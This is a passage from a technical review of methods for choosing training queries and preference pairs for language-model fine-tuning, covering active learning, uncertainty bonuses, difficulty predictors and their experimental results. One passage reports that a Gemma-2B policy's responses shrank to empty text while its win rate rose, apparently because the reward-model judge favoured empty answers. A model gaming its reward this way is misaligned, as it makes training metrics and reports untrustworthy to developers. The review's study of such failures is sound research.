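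Here pᵢ is the probability from model i, and H is entropy in bits. The average probability is 0.5 for both queries, so the first term is 1 for both. A probability of 0.95 or 0.05 has an entropy of 0.29, so the deposit query scores 0.71, while the neighbour query scores 0. Ranking by average probability alone would treat the two queries as equally uncertain.

The zero assumes that the ensemble has already learned that people are divided. Before it has been trained on labels for similar queries, its members would probably disagree about the neighbour as well, and BALD would request labels there too.

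### When labellers disagree

If the developer wants one reward model that predicts the average labeller, another label on the neighbour query is almost worthless once the model predicts the even split. Training on that label with DPO could even do harm, because it pushes the policy towards whichever side the labeller happened to take.

The label can still be valuable if the developer wants to know who prefers what. Suppose people fall into two groups of equal size, and one picks the first response 90% of the time and the other 10%. A model has 1 bit of uncertainty about a label if it isn't given the labeller's group, and 0.47 bits if it is. Recording each labeller's group can therefore remove more than half of the uncertainty. A developer has good reason to collect many labels on such a query when deciding whether the policy should take a side, set out both views or ask a question first.

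Labellers often disagree about which of two responses is better. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas et al., 2024) puts typical agreement between labellers at 60 to 75%. If every pair were equally contentious, this would mean that 72 to 85% of people favour the more popular response. But labellers would also agree 75% of the time if they were unanimous on half the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest. Neither an average agreement rate nor a dataset with one label per pair can distinguish these situations.

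Finding contested queries also takes many labels. If twenty people compare one pair of responses and split ten to ten, the true share of people who prefer the first response could still be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. It would probably take fewer labels to collect repeated labels on a small random sample and look for the kinds of query that divide people than to label every query repeatedly.

### The information matrix and the uncertainty bonus

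With a linear reward, a developer can calculate uncertainty without an ensemble. Let φ(x, a) be a list of numerical features of response a to query x, such as the output of a language model's last hidden layer, and let the reward be φ(x, a)ᵀθ, where θ is an unknown list of weights. For two responses a and a′, write z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′). The Bradley-Terry probability that a is preferred is then σ(zᵀθ). After some labels, the information matrix is

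H = λI + Σ σ′(zₛᵀθ̂) zₛzₛᵀ,

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs, θ̂ is the current estimate of θ, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The factor σ′ = σ(1 − σ) is 0.25 when the model gives even odds and 0.0475 when it is 95% sure, so labels that the model could already predict add little information. The uncertainty bonus of a new pair is

b(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

For example, suppose the two features are politeness and legal accuracy. The developer has labelled 36 pairs that differ by 1 in politeness alone and 4 that differ by 1 in accuracy alone. If λ = 1 and the model still gives even odds on all of them, H has 10 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

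| Candidate pair | Difference z | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Two emails that differ in politeness | (1, 0) | 0.32 |
| Two answers that differ in accuracy | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
| Two letters that differ in both | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 |

The developer should label the answers that differ in accuracy. Their bonus then falls to 0.67, and it would take 32 such labels to lower it to the emails' bonus.

The bonus depends on both the query and the two responses being compared. If the responses have the same features, z is zero and the model learns nothing from the label, however unfamiliar the query is. Choosing queries and choosing which responses to compare are therefore separate decisions. *ActiveUltraFeedback* is about choosing responses. Many active methods make both choices at once, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of queries contributes.

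### A query that uniform sampling misses

In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use this bonus to choose both the query and the responses. Their method finds the pair of responses with the largest bonus for each query, then labels the query whose pair has the largest bonus overall. They also prove that sampling queries uniformly can fail.

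The theorem is about a learner that draws T queries uniformly, fits θ to the labels by maximum likelihood, and then gives each query the response with the highest estimated reward. For some label budget and some set of queries, this learner very likely has a constant gap to the best policy, measured by the reward lost on the worst query rather than the average one. The proof assumes a linear reward with known features, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a budget far smaller than the number of queries, N.

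The hard case has two responses per query, and the same one is always better. The difference z is (1, 0) on N − 1 ordinary queries and (−1/2, √3/2) on one unusual query. The true weights are θ\* = α(1/2, √3/2), so the better response leads by α/2 on every query.

1. A uniform sample misses the unusual query with probability (1 − 1/N)ᵀ, where the exponent is the budget T.
2. Das and colleagues set α = 2 ln(N − 1), which makes each label correct with probability 1 − 1/N. The chance that the sample misses the unusual query and every label is correct is then at least 1 − 2T/N.
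3. These labels carry information only about the first feature. The maximum-likelihood estimate, restricted to the same length as θ\*, is (α, 0).
4. On the unusual query, this estimate predicts a difference of −α/2. The policy picks the worse response and loses α/2.

With 10,000 queries and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the loss is about 9.2. A learner that uses the bonus would avoid this loss. Labelling an ordinary query lowers the bonus of the other ordinary queries more than it lowers the unusual query's bonus, so the learner labels the unusual query first or second. One correct label for each type of query is then enough for maximum likelihood to recover θ\* exactly.

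The abstract says that uniform sampling "leads to a policy that suffers a constant sub-optimality", but the theorem shows only that this can happen. If users send all 10,000 queries equally often, a loss of 9.2 on one of them averages to less than 0.001. The result therefore matters when a rare query has serious consequences, such as one about a medical emergency. The construction also assumes that the unusual query is worth getting right, but the bonus, like k-center selection, can favour garbled text too.

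Das and colleagues prove that the gap for their own method shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound also grows with √κ, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/σ′. In the example with 10,000 queries, κ is about 100 million. Even if every other factor in the bound were 1, it would take over a million labels to bring the bound below 9.2. So the general guarantee doesn't explain why the method succeeds in the hard case, although the direct calculation does.

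In the first experiment, a sentiment classifier labelled pairs of film reviews written by GPT-2. A reward model trained on an actively chosen 5% of the 5,000 pairs was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In the second, with Gemma-2B and HH-RLHF, the policy trained on actively chosen pairs beat the one trained on random pairs by 60 to 40. But the team took 4,500 of the 8,000 pairs in the training pool from those with a reward difference between −1 and 1, to make careful selection important. The same reward model also served as the true reward and judged the outcome. The experiments therefore show that the method can work when random pairs are often uninformative and no people are involved.

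### Choosing a batch without repetition

Developers send queries out for labeling in batches. If the ensemble is uncertain about one question on foreign deposit law, it is probably uncertain about fifty similar ones, and BALD will put them all in the same batch. Melo and colleagues blame this repetition, along with poor uncertainty estimates, for an earlier finding that BALD did no better than random selection.

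Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for variety. It picks the pair that maximizes

U(x, a, a′) + β · (entropy of the labelled queries' embeddings if x joins them),

where β sets the balance between the two terms. To estimate the entropy, the method measures how far x is from its nearest neighbours in the whole pool and counts how many labelled queries lie within that distance. A query in a sparse region with few labelled neighbours scores highest. The method updates the counts after every choice, so the batch spreads out even though U stays fixed until the labels arrive. Unlike clustering, this needs no fixed groups. To keep the ensemble cheap, the team trained several small networks on the output of one frozen language model.

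The BAL-PM team tested it on human labels for summaries, with a pool of about 93,000 pairs from Reddit. It needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out Reddit labels equally well, and about 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the training pool. These large savings in labels correspond to small differences in prediction. On the Reddit data, the curves for all methods run from a loss of about 0.63 to 0.61 per pair, while guessing gives 0.69. The team did not train a policy with the preference model.

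*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty with the policy itself. It keeps the same bonus formula but replaces the fixed feature difference z with the difference between the gradients of DPO's implicit reward on the two responses. A pair scores high if training on it would move the policy's parameters in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. The method computes gradients only for a small set of add-on weights, compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers and scales it to length 1. Like BAL-PM, it updates its record of what the batch covers after choosing each pair.

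In each round, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 random queries, and *ActiveDPO* chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labelling. Lin and colleagues tested three policies of 2 to 7 billion parameters on summaries and long answers to factual questions. They report higher average rewards than with random selection, an earlier heuristic method or the method of Das and colleagues. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, and the scoring used only 100 queries per task. The comparison with Das and colleagues' method is uneven because that method kept its original responses, while *ActiveDPO* used fresh ones from the improving policy.

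In a side experiment, the team fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One dataset produced the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. Two versions of the same model can therefore need different preference data, which suggests that a query's value may not carry over between models. However, the experiment compared whole datasets, not selected pairs.

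### The size of the uncertainty or its location

Statisticians have long used the information matrix, also called the Fisher information, to plan experiments. D-optimal design chooses data to maximize the determinant of H, which makes the region of plausible values for θ as small as possible. Adding one pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + σ′·b(z)², so the greedy choice is the pair with the largest σ′·b(z)². In the table above, σ′ is the same for every pair, and the greedy choice is again the accuracy pair. G-optimal design minimizes the largest uncertainty over all pairs, and Das and colleagues' rule of labelling the pair with the largest bonus is a greedy version of it.

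Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that these are the wrong goals for preference data. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 4 ± 2 for one pair and 0.05 ± 0.25 for another. The first interval is much wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the model already knows which response is better. The second interval is narrow but includes zero. Zhao and Jun therefore measure how far an interval would have to shrink to exclude zero:

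remaining uncertainty = D(z) − |zᵀθ̂|,

where D is half the width of the interval. This gives −2 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second, so their greedy method labels the second.

They prove that the difference can be large. In their example, there are d pairs, each depending on its own feature. The true reward difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. To find the better response in every pair, the G-optimal rule needs labels in proportion to d/ε², because it spreads them almost evenly. The greedy method needs d + 1/ε², because it stops labelling a pair once the answer is clear. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the G-optimal rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy method needs 200.

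Whether the saving matters depends on the developer's goal. When the reward difference is 0.1, about 52.5% of people prefer the better response, and choosing the wrong one loses only 0.1 in reward. In the example, the greedy method uses half its labels on this pair. In the extreme case, if people divide exactly evenly on the neighbour query, no number of labels will make the interval exclude zero, and the method could keep requesting labels for a pair in which neither response is better. Zhao and Jun rule out this case by assuming that every pair has a nonzero reward difference. BALD handles it better because it stops requesting labels once the models all predict even odds.

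In their main experiment, they trained a linear reward model on frozen features from Gemma 2, using HH-RLHF labels in batches of 50, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their greedy method was the most accurate on held-out pairs. D-optimal design did well at first and then improved slowly. Picking the pairs closest to even odds started slowly but caught up. This fits the formula, which combines the two signals.

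They also had each reward model pick the best of eight responses to 1,000 queries and scored the picks with two other reward models. The greedy method scored higher than all five alternatives, but its lead over D-optimal design was one of the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals include zero. So there is reasonable evidence that the interval's location helps to predict labels, and weaker evidence that it helps to choose responses. They leave open the effect on a trained policy.

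### Active against random selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) compares active and random selection in online DPO, where the policy writes new responses throughout training. The active method first picks the queries with the highest response entropy, the average negative log-probability of the policy's responses. From these queries, it picks the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The random method picks pairs uniformly, with the same number of labels and training steps.

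The team used four policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with 10,000 examples each for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Several reward models and three versions of GPT-5 served in turn as judges. The team measured the trained policy's win rate against its starting point and its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. Each result is the mean of three runs.

Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons. The table lists all six comparisons with GPT-5 judges, then three in which random selection lost a lot of benchmark accuracy.

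| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate: random | Active | Accuracy change: random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 | 78.5 | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 65.1 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1 | 51.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
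| Instructions, GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4 | 49.1 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 | 96.5 | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit. But with the GPT-5 judges, active selection lost to random selection in all six comparisons, by an average of 7.6 points. In two of them, it left the policy no better than it was before training.

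Three runs are too few to tell whether active selection makes collapse less likely, even though the last three rows look like strong evidence for it. Those rows also don't fit the team's remark that the stabilizing effect of active selection never leads to meaningful gains in win rate. But accuracy in the random runs had standard deviations of 14 to 16 points, which is about what one collapsed run in three would produce. Runs with active selection also collapsed in some settings. With DeBERTa as the judge for general instructions, Llama lost 9.4 points of accuracy on average under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection.

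A high win rate can be a sign of collapse. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, a reward model trained for safety, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70%, apparently because the judge rated empty responses above the starting model's answers.

Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, the difference is about 14 cents per cycle, which would be small compared with the cost of expert labels if the selection helped.

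These results count against one selection rule more than against active learning in general. High response entropy isn't the same as uncertainty about the reward, and because the measure isn't adjusted for length, it favours queries with long answers. A large implicit gap means the policy already strongly favours one response, so the rule picks nearly the opposite of what Zhao and Jun recommend. Lin and colleagues also found that a rule of this kind did worse than random selection with Llama-2. Nobody has yet tested BAL-PM or *ActiveDPO* in the same way, and Oh and colleagues only tested models of up to 7 billion parameters.

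### Dividing the labels between people and models

Active learning leaves most of the pool unlabelled. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) has the policy label the queries it seems confident about and sends the rest to an outside labeller. The policy answers each query eight times. A response with the most common final answer becomes the chosen one, and a response with the least common becomes the rejected one. The pair counts as reliable if the most common answer appears in about half or more of the eight responses.

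Each round allows 300 outside labels. Some go to the pairs with the least agreement among the eight answers. Others go to pairs that look reliable but whose queries are far, in the policy's internal representation, from any the labeller has confirmed. This is meant to catch mistakes the policy makes consistently, and it seems to work. On one set of school mathematics problems, 83% of the pairs flagged this way were wrong. The remaining pairs that look reliable go straight into training. The policy also writes new queries modelled on the confirmed ones and labels them itself.

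Xu and colleagues compared this with random selection and three active methods on mathematics and physics problems, with two policies. After four rounds, their method had the highest accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.8 points over the best alternative. (The introduction gives the lead as 4 to 8 points, which their results table doesn't support.) The advantage doesn't come from choosing better queries for the outside labeller:

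| Training data, Llama 3-8B | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, outside labels only | 34.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| Entropy and preference uncertainty, outside labels only | 39.4 | 13.1 | 14.9 |
| *COACT*, outside labels only | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| *COACT*, with the policy's own labels and new queries | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

With outside labels alone, the method did worse than an existing active method on all three tests. The gain comes from the extra data that the policy itself labels.

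The existing active method also beat random selection in five of the six comparisons, by an average of 3.3 points over all six. This conflicts with Oh and colleagues' results. One reason may be that the method, as Xu and colleagues describe it, favours pairs with an uncertain preference, not a large gap. Another may be that these problems have correct answers. The outside labeller was GPT-5, which was given the reference answers, so labels could remove nearly all the uncertainty.

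A theorem in the same paper shows roughly how the two sources of labels compare. If the policy's labels are wrong with probability ε, each is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a correct label. At an error rate of 20%, 3,000 policy labels are worth 1,080 correct ones, but at 45% they are worth only 30. The formula assumes random errors, but a policy that always makes the same mistake produces errors that all point in one direction.

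No person labelled anything in these experiments, and the method doesn't carry over easily to queries on which people disagree. If a policy writes eight polite emails, there is no final answer to count. On the neighbour query, a policy might recommend reporting the subletter all eight times. The method would treat that agreement as a sign of reliability and would probably train on it without requesting a human label.

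## Predicting a query's value before training

Most of the criteria described so far need responses, rewards or labels. Generating five responses to each query in a pool of a million produces five million responses, most of them for queries that the developer will then drop. A predictor that uses less information could avoid much of this work. The table orders the available predictors by the information they need.

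| What the predictor needs | What it predicts | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Difficulty or usefulness, as a model judges it | One embedding or one short judgement |
| Another model's responses | The policy's pass rate | About 16 responses from a smaller model |
| The policy's hidden states or first few hundred tokens | How strongly the query affects the policy's answer | One response or the start of one |
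| A few of the policy's full responses | Pass rate, mean reward or spread | 4 to 64 responses |
| The history of the training run | Pass rate at the next step | Little extra once training has begun |

None of them predicts the value of a query as defined earlier, which is its effect on the trained model.

### From the text

The simplest approach is to have a model read the query and judge how hard it is. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares this with other predictors during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. For one predictor, the policy judged each query's difficulty. Another averaged the known failure rates of a few reference queries, giving more weight to those whose embeddings were more similar to the query's. The rest used the randomness of the policy's responses or its past results. The paper checks every prediction against the policy's actual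 failure rate on fresh responses.

All the existing predictors were off by more than 0.25 on average, or about two responses in eight. Chance differences between two sets of fresh responses account for an error of about 0.17. The predictions also got worse after about 40 training steps, because the policy had changed.

The team then trained on queries with a predicted failure rate of 0.5. Accuracy on 500 test problems was 67.4% with random selection and 69.8% with either the policy's own judgements or the team's improved predictor, although the predictor estimated difficulty much more accurately. The standard error is about two points, so even the lead over random selection could be chance. More accurate predictions did help the policy reach a given accuracy in fewer steps, so better prediction seems to affect the speed of training more than the final result.

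Text ratings of open-ended queries gave mixed results in the RIP experiments, and a fixed rating can't reflect what a particular policy has already learned.

### From a smaller model's answers

*ThinkPrior*, from September 2026, uses a smaller model's pass rates to predict U(p), the chance that a GRPO group contains both right and wrong answers. The policy's pass rate p is unknown at the start, so the method represents it with a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, α and β, work like counts of right and wrong answers, and its mean is α/(α + β). For groups of G responses, the expected value of U(p) is

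E[U(p)] = 1 − (α)_G / (α + β)_G − (β)_G / (α + β)_G,

where (a)_G is the product a(a + 1)…(a + G − 1).

With α = β = 1, every pass rate is equally likely, and for G = 8 the result is 1 − 2/9, or 0.778. If the developer knows that p is exactly 0.5, the result is 0.992. The mean pass rate is 0.5 in both cases, but the policy might always or never solve an unknown query. Without information about individual queries, the developer has to score them all 0.778 and can't rank them.

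To get that information, the smaller model answers each query 16 times. If a share φ of its answers is correct, the method sets α = 4φ + 0.001 and β = 4(1 − φ) + 0.001. The 16 answers count as only about four because they come from a different model.

| Smaller model's correct answers | Expected U(p) |
|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0.891 |
| 4 of 16 | 0.721 |
| 0 or 16 of 16 | 0.001 |

At each step, the policy trains on the highest-scoring queries, and the method adds the policy's own results to the counts. If the policy gets four of eight answers right on the first query in the table, the score rises from 0.891 to 0.966. If it gets all eight right, the score falls to 0.678.

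The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 250 mathematics problems for 60 steps, with eight queries per step and eight responses per query. The priors came from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The comparison included MoPPS and GRESO, two methods that learn only from the run's history. Each result is the mean of three runs.

| Selection method | Groups without a signal, first ten steps | Final accuracy on MATH500 |
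|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 37.9% | 54.5% |
| MoPPS | 42.5% | 56.1% |
| GRESO | 41.3% | 52.5% |
| Expected U(p), uniform prior | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Expected U(p), smaller model's prior | 13.8% | 56.1% |

MoPPS and GRESO were no better than uniform sampling in these first steps, when they had almost no history to learn from. The team then ran the last two methods sixteen times each. The smaller model's priors reduced the number of early groups without a signal by 55%, but accuracy rose by only 0.68 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 3.5. The reduction also disappeared as training went on. Over all 60 steps, runs with these priors wasted an average of 968 of 3,840 responses, compared with 885 for runs with a uniform prior. With a larger pool of 1,200 problems and 200 steps, runs with the smaller model's priors wasted 17% fewer responses than those with a uniform prior, although the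 results of individual runs overlapped.

The priors also reduced the number of responses needed for *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling, which discards groups without a signal and draws replacements. Over three runs with the priors and three without, the average fell 10.6%, from 8,256 to 7,381, and accuracy was 60.5% either way.

These savings don't account for the compute used to generate the smaller model's answers. The 250 problems required 4,000 answers, more than the policy generated in an entire run without dynamic sampling. If the compute per response is proportional to model size, 4,000 responses from the 3-billion-parameter model take as much compute as about 1,700 from the policy. The priors save 875 policy responses in one run with dynamic sampling, so the developer has to use them for about two runs to recover the compute spent producing them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gave equally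 good early results in a smaller test. If that also holds with dynamic sampling, its priors would save roughly as much compute in one run as they took to produce.

The priors are worst at ranking the queries that the method has to choose between. The smaller model's pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.62 with reference pass rates from 32 responses per problem, but only 0.38 among the 76 problems with U(p) above 0.8. The smaller model solved 21 of these 76 either always or never, so those 21 started near the bottom of the ranking. Most of the 76 still entered training by step 30, but the method can't correct the score of a query it never selects.

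### From the start of the policy's answer

Two recent methods predict which queries are useful from a single response by the policy, without correct answers or rewards. One is SHIFT, introduced in *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026). It measures how far the policy's hidden state, the vector inside the network, moves between the start and end of the policy's most probable response. It then selects high-scoring queries that are far apart from one another, much like k-center selection. The paper reports better results than other training-free methods on both mathematical and medical questions.

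Generating a full response can be wasteful, because a policy that always picks the most probable token sometimes repeats itself until it runs out of space. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, found that 26 to 32% of such responses never finished. Their method, LIFT, published in October, uses only the first K tokens. It measures how much more probable these tokens are when the policy can see the query:

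score(x) = Σ log [ π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ], for t from 1 to K.

If the query raises the probability of one token from 0.1 to 0.4 and of another from 0.2 to 0.6, and leaves the rest unchanged, the score is log 4 + log 3, or about 2.5. To choose K, the method scores longer responses for a random 10% of the pool and finds the point where the total has reached 90 or 95% of its final value. This was around 300 tokens for the two models tested.

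LIFT generated 3.4 to 9.1 times fewer tokens than SHIFT, though the abstract gives the lower figure as 3.7. The team used each method to choose a few queries, trained on them with GRPO for 270 steps, and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks and four runs.

| Policy and pool | Queries chosen | Random | SHIFT | LIFT | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 7 of 350 | 36.7 | 37.1 | 36.0 | 39.4 |
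| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 14 of 350 | 38.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, LIMR | 28 of 1,389 | 39.2 | 39.9 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, LIMR | 56 of 1,389 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, LIMR | 28 of 1,389 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, LIMR | 56 of 1,389 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 56.6 |

On average, LIFT beat random selection by 0.4 points and SHIFT by 0.3, both small differences compared with the variation between runs. There was also little room to do better, since 28 random queries from the LIMR pool already did about as well as all 1,389. Li and colleagues had selected the problems in that pool by reward trajectory, so a random draw from it starts with an advantage.

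Other results suggest that this experiment can't distinguish good selections from bad ones. SHIFT chose 56 queries for the DeepSeek model, which failed all sixteen attempts at 46 of them, so those 46 gave it little to learn from. A version of SHIFT that stops when the response starts to repeat itself also chose 56 queries, and only five were the same as the original's, yet the two versions scored 57.1 and 57.0.

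Since LIFT needs no checker, a developer could apply it to open-ended queries, but the experiments cover only mathematics. A high score means that the query strongly affects the answer, not that it is useful for training. The fragment "landlord deposit flat 14 months" might well score high, because its unusual words would shape the policy's answer.

### From a few full responses

Sampling responses from the policy measures its pass rate directly, but a few responses leave that rate quite uncertain. Suppose we assume a uniform prior over the pass rate and sample four responses to a query. If two are correct, expected U(p) for a group of eight rises from 0.778 to 0.930. If none is correct, it falls only to 0.615, because a policy that solves a query one time in five will fail four times in a row 41% of the time. Four responses also require half as much sampling as a full training group.

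For open-ended queries, the same approach gives the mean reward, the preference variance or RIP's measures. With DPO, the developer needs several responses to each selected query anyway to build the preference pair, so a predictor can save at most the compute for responding to dropped queries. If half the queries pass the filter, a perfect predictor that used no compute would halve the compute needed to generate responses.

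### From the history of a run

Once reinforcement learning has started, every step produces pass rates without extra computation. MoPPS keeps a Beta estimate for each query and updates it whenever the policy trains on that query. GRESO looks at each query's past rewards and usually skips queries whose groups have given no signal, but sometimes tries them again. Both methods treat each query separately, so they have no information about queries the policy hasn't tried.

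*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) presents GPS, a method that uses results from some queries to help predict the pass rates of others. GPS trains a small network on the results of the whole run. The network summarizes recent results in a vector that represents the policy's current ability, then combines this vector with a query's embedding to predict the query's pass rate. GPS favours queries that have a predicted pass rate near 0.5 and differ from one another and from the previous batch.

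The team also proves that the best possible predictor using the whole history has an expected squared error no larger than that of the best predictor using only a query's own history. The two errors differ by the expected squared gap between the two predictions. So the shared history can contain useful information, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a small network will find it.

Two DeepSeek models were trained on about 40,000 math problems, and accuracy was averaged over five math benchmarks. The comparison includes PCL, which uses a language model to estimate difficulty.

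| Selection method | 1.5B model: accuracy | Hours | 7B model: accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 54.9 | 16 | 65.5 | 40 |
| GRESO | 55.2 | 27 | 65.8 | 53 |
| MoPPS | 55.4 | 17 | 65.9 | 42 |
| PCL | 55.8 | 17 | 66.5 | 50 |
| Dynamic sampling | 56.5 | 30 | 67.0 | 77 |
| GPS | 56.5 | 16 | 67.4 | 49 |

Qu and colleagues report that GPS needs up to 69% fewer responses than dynamic sampling. Compared with uniform sampling, it improved accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points and made faster progress per step. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GPS took nine hours longer than uniform sampling because the policy learned to write longer responses. But it matched or slightly beat dynamic sampling while taking about half to two-thirds as long, which makes it the most convincing of these predictors for mathematical training.

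The improved predictor from Zhou and colleagues corrects for outdated results. It stores old responses and weights each by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its original probability. Suppose the policy has given one correct and one incorrect answer to a query. If the correct answer is now three times as probable as before and the incorrect one half as probable, the estimated pass rate is 3/(3 + 0.5), or 0.86, instead of 0.5. This requires recomputing the probabilities of the stored responses, but not generating new ones. For queries with no stored responses, the method uses embeddings.

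GPS comes closest to predicting a query's value from its text alone. Once training has provided enough results, its network needs only the text of a new query. After training, the network's predictions correlated with the policy's success on most of the unseen test sets. The correlation was weaker on subjects far from the training data, so a network trained on mathematics would probably predict poorly on requests for polite emails.

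### How far selection carries over between models

If the same queries are useful for training several models, a developer can select queries with a small model and train a large one on them. *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025), another version of their study of difficulty, ranked the UltraFeedback queries by mean reward for two policies, Tulu-3-8B-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The rank correlation was 0.68. More than 9,000 queries, about 59% of the hardest quarter, were in that quarter for both policies. The overlap expected by chance is 25%.

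This is probably higher than it would be for unrelated models, because both policies come from the same base model. A similar ranking also doesn't mean that training on the queries has a similar effect on both policies. As described earlier, the hardest quarter was clearly worse than easier queries for Tulu but about as good for Llama.

To test the effect of selection, Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct with DPO on WildChat queries. They filtered the queries with RIP, using responses from either the 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

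| Filter | Queries | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| 8B model | 18,184 | 64.5 | 76.7 | 58.6 |
| 70B model | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |

The smaller model's filter gave 76% of the gain on AlpacaEval, half on Arena-Hard and nearly all on WildBench. This is the best evidence that selection for preference training can carry over to a larger model. However, it comes from one pair of models in closely related families, and the experiment did not include a random subset of the same size for comparison.

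Filtering with the 8B model saves less compute than the difference in model size suggests, because the 70B model still has to answer the queries that pass. If the 8B model generates 64 responses per query, the 70B model generates 32, and the compute per response is proportional to model size, filtering reduces the total compute spent generating responses by about a third.

### The open problem

The open problem is to estimate value(x | S), as defined earlier, for a new open-ended query x before generating any response to it, where S is the set of queries already selected.

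The methods above solve easier problems than predicting a query's value. ThinkPrior, MoPPS, GRESO and GPS predict the pass rate or the chance of a signal. Both are proxies for value and depend on an automatic checker. A query may give a signal at every step and still teach the policy nothing that improves the final test score. Most of these scores also don't depend on S, so they don't detect redundancy. GPS reduces this problem by making each batch more diverse, but it doesn't estimate how much a query adds to the ones already used.

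Among the known criteria for selecting preference data, only text ratings and clusters can be computed from the query alone. The criteria used by Guo and colleagues and by the RIP team also require sampled responses, and those used by Qi and colleagues require finished preference pairs. None of these teams tries to predict its measure from the query.

A developer could adapt GPS's approach to predict a query's value before training. With a million queries, the developer could sample five responses to each of 5,000 random ones, compute the preference variance or the reward of the worst response, and train a small network to predict that number from the query's embedding. This would take 25,000 responses instead of the five million needed to sample every query. However, errors would accumulate because the network only approximates the proxy, which is itself an imperfect predictor of value.

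Suppose the network's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy, and the proxy has a correlation of 0.3 with value. If all three follow a normal distribution and the predictions are related to value only through the proxy, their correlation with value is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The top 10% of a normal distribution averages 1.76 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting the top 10% of queries by predicted score raises average value by 0.18 × 1.76 = 0.32 standard deviations. Selecting by the proxy itself would raise it by 0.53, and selecting by true value would raise it by 1.76. Improving the network can therefore increase the gain to at most 0.53. Any further gain requires a better proxy, and nobody knows how strongly the existing proxies correlate with value.

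### Measuring value in groups

To find that correlation, a developer needs measured values to compare with the predictions, but the effect of a single query is too small to measure. In the RIP experiments, training on 20,000 unfiltered queries raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval score by 27.5 points, or about 0.0014 points per query. If repeated runs of one recipe vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, a developer needs about 16/d² runs with the query and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5% level. For an average query, that is roughly eight million runs with it and eight million without.

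For a cluster of 1,000 such queries, the expected effect is about 1.4 points and eight runs each are enough. This estimate is optimistic because Yu and colleagues found that the gains levelled off as they added queries, so removing 1,000 from a large set would matter less. Reinforcement learning can also be much noisier. Final accuracy ranged from 45.2% to 61.2% across the sixteen *ThinkPrior* runs, which differed only by chance.

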